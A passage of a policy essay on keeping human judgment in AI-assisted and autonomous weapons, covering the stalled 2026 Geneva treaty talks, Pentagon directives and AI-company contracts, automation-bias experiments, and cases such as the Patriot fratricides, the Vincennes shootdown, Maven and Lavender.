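The treaty's Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start those negotiations, but did not agree to do so. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a treaty supporter's account, describes how the proposal was weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on the last morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected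 to those words as well, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The experts now have a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

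Published counts of the states in favour vary widely because they measure support for different things.

| When | States | What they supported | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiating on the basis of the rolling text | Automated Decision Research |
| March 2026 session | 41 | The same, including 26 states for the first time | Automated Decision Research |
| March 2026 session | Over 70 | A binding standard of human control, or of judgment and control | Lieber Institute |
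| By September 2026 | 76 | Negotiating on the basis of the experts' text | Automated Decision Research |
| By September 2026 | 130 | A legally binding instrument in general | Automated Decision Research |
| November 2026 | 98 | Negotiating a binding instrument, or being open to it | JURIST, citing Stop Killer Robots |

Most of the treaty's parties therefore wanted to go further than the conference did. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without a Russian or American veto, but it wouldn't bind either country unless that country joined.

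### The Pentagon's directive and its suppliers

The US standard may also be about to change. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The deadline fell on 3 September, during the experts' last session in Geneva. According to Tan, the government had not published a new version by late September. Tan also writes that several provisions of the 2023 directive resembled ones the US had helped delete from the UN text.

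The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force. An army could satisfy that definition by correcting a weapon after a bad strike, when it is too late to protect the person hit.

In a letter about the revision, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops. The question matters more as the weapons spread. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and on 2 December Vincent (2026) reported on the memo for setting it up in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

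AI companies have also tried to set limits. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to restrict the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Lieber Institute reports that the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" and then reached an agreement with OpenAI that referred to existing policy requirements for human control. Unless that agreement specifies which version of the policy applies, its protection could change when the policy does.

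The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders and accountable commanders should decide how to fight, and that soldiers can't depend on a tool that a company might switch off. The memorandum goes further and directs the government to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system the forces rely on without federal knowledge and approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

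But a limit that both sides accept before deployment is very different from a switch that a company could use mid-battle. The developer also knows more than a commander about how a model fails, and tracing requires somebody to have that knowledge. A developer that thinks its model is too unreliable to choose targets alone has a good reason to say so in the contract, especially when "any lawful use" depends on law that governments have just failed to agree on.

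The restriction Anthropic sought would still have left a large gap. It concerned fully autonomous weapons, so it would not have covered a model that lists 1,000 targets for people to approve, even if they spent only seconds on each.

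## Whether better machine understanding keeps people in the decision

A commander might expect a machine that understands people to be easier to control, since it would need fewer corrections and would know when to consult someone. One argument reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. If a machine reads people poorly, humans have to correct it.
2. In combat, they often can't do so fast enough.
3. If a machine reads people well, it has less reason to consult humans.
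4. So the human role shrinks whether or not machines get better at reading people.

The claim that humans have to correct a machine that reads intent poorly holds only if an army has already decided to use the machine around people. The army could instead keep it away from people, for example by letting it fire only at missiles over open sea.

Some decisions leave people too little time. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that human supervision of a weapon that can fire by itself fails under realistic conditions, partly for this reason. But more time doesn't guarantee that people will correct a mistake. Observers followed Zemerai Ahmadi's car in Kabul for eight hours and still mistook it for a threat.

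The argument also does not account for a machine that understands its own squad well and a farmer badly. Its supervisors would have to recognise which case they are dealing with, which may be as hard as understanding the farmer themselves.

### A wrong classification and a misread altitude

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery without hurting anyone. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) counts these three incidents as a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

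In automatic mode, a Patriot fires at threats unless someone overrides it, while in semi-automatic mode it identifies threats and a person has to order the shot. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, Army guidance made automatic mode the default, and training relied on rote drills. In some of the incidents, a Patriot in semi-automatic mode misidentified an aircraft and an operator approved the attack. Breaking Defense reports that the F/A-18 was lost after the Army had introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

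People had an earlier chance to correct Patriot, because its fault in distinguishing friend from foe had shown up in training exercises. The Defense Science Board could not work out why nobody had fixed it.

The USS *Vincennes* had almost the opposite problem. On 3 July 1988 the warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, which suggested an attack. They had about four minutes between the aircraft appearing on radar and the decision to fire.

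The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so controllers had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator. Ding also describes evidence that Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. A crew member who asked about the old number would then have received accurate information about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

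*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected that identification. Ding's account supports the weaker claim that the altitude data were right. If the track-number explanation is correct, the crew may never have knowingly rejected anything.

A better classifier would probably have saved the Tornado, but it might not have saved the airliner, because the ship already had the evidence that should have reassured its crew.

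### How often people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered a second opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

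People with the least background in AI switched after 20% of the AI's suggestions. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

But switching isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice may be good. Participants had got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would score 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

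Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey, using the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, including those where the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

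The cadets also paid more attention than the comparison group to whether an adviser had been tested. They switched after 8.5% of suggestions from well-tested advisers and 4.6% from advisers still in testing, while the comparison group switched at nearly the same rate for both. Military training may explain this difference, but the experiment can't show that it does, partly because the comparison group, who were members of the public, had answered three years earlier.

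Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure looks inflated because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. A cadet who then kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice. The analysis has 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 expected from five easy rounds for each cadet and AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

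People deferred far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong.

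| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The results probably differ from those of the aircraft experiments in large part because people had less to check their answers against. In the easy aircraft rounds, they could compare the picture with a guide. In Holbrook and colleagues' task, they had only their memory of an image shown for two-thirds of a second, and those who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with. The task was not modelled on real targeting, and the participants weren't selected for military experience. Still, an operator judging from grainy video why a man is digging also has no guide to check against.

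Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found that advice can shift people's values, although defenders of human oversight often assume that the machine will supply facts and people will supply values. In the study, 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even at the expense of civilians, 30 cadets (48%) changed their choice, with almost no difference between robot and human advisers. When the adviser then urged them to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have happened simply because the cadets were asked three times.

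Removing the machine may not restore independent judgment either. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it.

### When the machine is nearly always right

People can become worse at supervising a machine as it improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that halted so often, and with such unhelpful error messages, that operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

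Even an attentive supervisor can contribute less as the machine improves. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 strikes, and an officer who can only veto them blocks half of the wrong ones but also 5% of the justified ones.

| Wrong strikes proposed | Wrong strikes blocked | Justified strikes blocked | How many times worse a wrong strike must be for the veto to be worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
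| 100 | 50 | 45 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 49.5 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 99.9 |

If a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as missing a fighter, as assumed earlier for the man with the pipe, the veto is clearly worthwhile when the machine makes ten mistakes in a thousand, but not when it makes one. On accuracy alone, then, there is less reason for a machine to consult people if it understands them well. But the machine would have to be extremely accurate, and someone would have to have measured that accuracy, before the veto did more harm than good.

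Accuracy is only one reason to consult a person. Even if a machine could establish for certain that a man means to mine the road, that wouldn't settle whether to shoot him, arrest him or reroute the convoy. Somebody also has to choose the weighting of 99 and answer for the result.

### Maven and Lavender

Decision-support systems leave the formal decision to a person. The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines data from many sources and uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 Iraq war. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days to reach them.

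If the two groups handled similar numbers of targets, the human work on each target fell by about 99%. Little was lost if the other 1,980 people had only been copying coordinates from one screen to another, but some of them may also have noticed when a building had become a school.

Accounts of Israel's Lavender disagree about where the human decision was made. The early reports of twenty-second approvals and the Israeli military's denial could both be true, since the military described what its rules required and the reporters described what officers did. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports were probably wrong. They say the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before accepting a target.

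That would make the choice of threshold very important. If commanders lowered the required probability from 95% to 80%, and the system was well calibrated, between 5% and 20% of the added names would be wrong before analysts reviewed them. Careful analysts could remove some of those names, but a commander would still have more influence over the list than any one analyst. Human control would remain, but it would be concentrated in fewer people.

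### Making the choice beforehand

The Department of Defense's 2018 *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* describes an armed machine that would serve as a wingman or teammate. It could do most of the work of identifying and tracking targets, ranking threats and assessing damage after an attack, leaving the operator to focus on "the identified threat and the decision to engage". C4ISRNET, a defence news site, reports that a chart in the roadmap schedules this wingman, with a human deciding whether to engage, for between 2029 and 2042.

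The operator of such a wingman would make the final decision but have little influence over the steps leading to it. If the machine ranks one van as the greatest threat and doesn't show a second van, the operator can refuse to attack the first but can't notice that the second better matches the intelligence.

Elise Annett and James Giordano raised a similar objection in May 2026, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*. They argue that an AI system may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets in ways that leave a person few options by the time it requests approval. But requiring approval for every step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. They want commanders to build their intent and limits into the software before an engagement.

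The model sorts a machine's behaviour by how quickly it changes. Low-frequency components change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits. High-frequency components are quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function W(f) strengthens or weakens the machine's activity A(f) at each frequency f to produce the behaviour S(f) that the machine shows. The weights keep the slow components stable and adjust the quick reactions to suit the context.

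This answers part of the argument about the shrinking human role, because people would shape every action the machine takes, including those too fast for anyone to approve. However, quick changes can be as important as slow ones. A soldier can surrender in a second by dropping his rifle and raising his hands. Weights that damp quick reactions to keep a drone on its mission might also damp the reaction that should stop the attack. The model allows for stronger reactions in some contexts, but somebody has to specify those contexts in advance, and the machine has to recognise them. Annett and Giordano describe the idea but don't report a test of it.

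### Using the human as a second opinion

Engineers can also build a machine that, when unsure, decides whether to ask its operator by comparing the harm a delay could cause with the harm a mistake could cause. As the machine gets better at inferring intent, it will ask less often. When questions are rare, the operator is less likely to press "P to proceed" out of habit, but may not have been following the situation when a question arrives.

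Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation. That may help, but participants in their experiments had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot gave a different one. A system could instead treat the person's first answer as final and hold fire whenever that answer differs from the machine's.

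Suppose a drone wrongly labels 5% of civilians as attackers, an officer looking at the same footage would wrongly label 10%, and their errors are independent. If the drone fires only when both label someone an attacker, it will fire at 0.5% of civilians. If the officer instead reviews the drone's proposals to fire and defers to the drone in 60% of disagreements, it will fire at 3.2% of civilians.

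To keep the officer's answers independent, the army would have to include some people the machine hadn't flagged. Otherwise the officer would know that the machine had flagged everyone they were asked about. The rule would also let more attackers escape, and the footage may lead the officer and the machine to the same error. But the rule gives the officer a useful part in the decision even when the machine is more accurate.

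### Who gets the time that machines save

The most optimistic reply is that machines that infer intent well will handle the easy cases and free people for the hard ones. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that systems which lighten people's mental load also encourage them to leave too much judgment to the machine. Whether people get more time for the hard cases also depends on what the army does with the time saved.

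Suppose an officer has 600 minutes to review 60 targets and spends ten minutes on each. A machine then cuts the review of 50 easy cases to one minute each, which leaves 55 minutes for each of the ten hard ones. But if the army responds by raising the workload, with the same share of hard cases, the time for each hard case falls to the original ten minutes at 240 targets and to seven minutes at 300.

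The roadmap's stated vision is for unmanned systems to "compress the warfighters' decision-making process", which suggests that the Pentagon wanted to use at least some of the gain to make decisions faster. An army that wanted its officers to spend longer on hard cases would have to cap the number of targets, and would face pressure to lift the cap whenever the enemy moved faster.

### The dispute over "teammate"

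The 2018 roadmap calls human-machine collaboration the "ultimate objective" and predicts that people will value machines as "critical teammates". Supporters of this language think it leads to better design. According to the roadmap, engineers had typically built controls around individual vehicles. It recommends starting from the team's mission instead, and building machines that explain their decisions and communicate their plans. Klein and colleagues' requirements, such as predictability and common ground, came from the same way of thinking.

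The *Vincennes* crew would have benefited from a system that drew attention to the airliner's climb, but designers can reach that conclusion without calling the machine a "teammate". Jaffe asked for the altitude indicator because he had served on warships with earlier versions of the system and knew what combat was like.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, criticizes talk of teaming for presenting people and machines as separate parts with complementary strengths, with the people in charge. In practice, working with a machine changes what a person notices and decides. The human in the loop can become "ornamental" and still take the blame. Bode borrows another scholar's term for this arrangement, "moral crumple zone".

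The official report on the *Vincennes* fits that description. Ding counted more than 70 references to the ship's captain in its 153 pages and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Investigators could assign blame this way without calling Aegis a teammate, so the word doesn't cause the problem. It may make the problem worse, though, by suggesting that the machine shares a responsibility it can't bear.

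Another criticism, made in War on the Rocks, is that people may trust their AI teammates too much. Holbrook and colleagues found that making a machine more like a person had only a small effect. People changed their answers in 68% to 69% of disagreements with robots that conversed with them, compared with 65% for a machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. Neither this experiment nor the aircraft studies tested the effect of the word "teammate", and the aircraft studies presented every adviser, human or AI, as a team member.

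According to JURIST, the Pentagon also says Maven will improve decisions "through human-machine teaming". Maven helps a small staff process far more targets, so critics can fairly ask whether "teaming" is a euphemism for replacing people.

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) describe how such projects keep going. They examined US military calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023 and found a recurring pattern they call the "one small problem" caveat. The military praises the progress so far but admits that a problem remains, and that problem becomes the reason for more funding. The roadmap similarly describes soldiers' and the public's lack of trust in autonomous systems as a "major roadblock", though their distrust could be a sign that the machines aren't ready.

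This criticism is hard to test, because an honest call for research has to mention unsolved problems. The criticism would be stronger if the military never cancelled or restricted a programme because of such a problem. The roadmap also recommends testing whether people's trust matches a machine's reliability, and those tests could give an army reasons to use a machine less.
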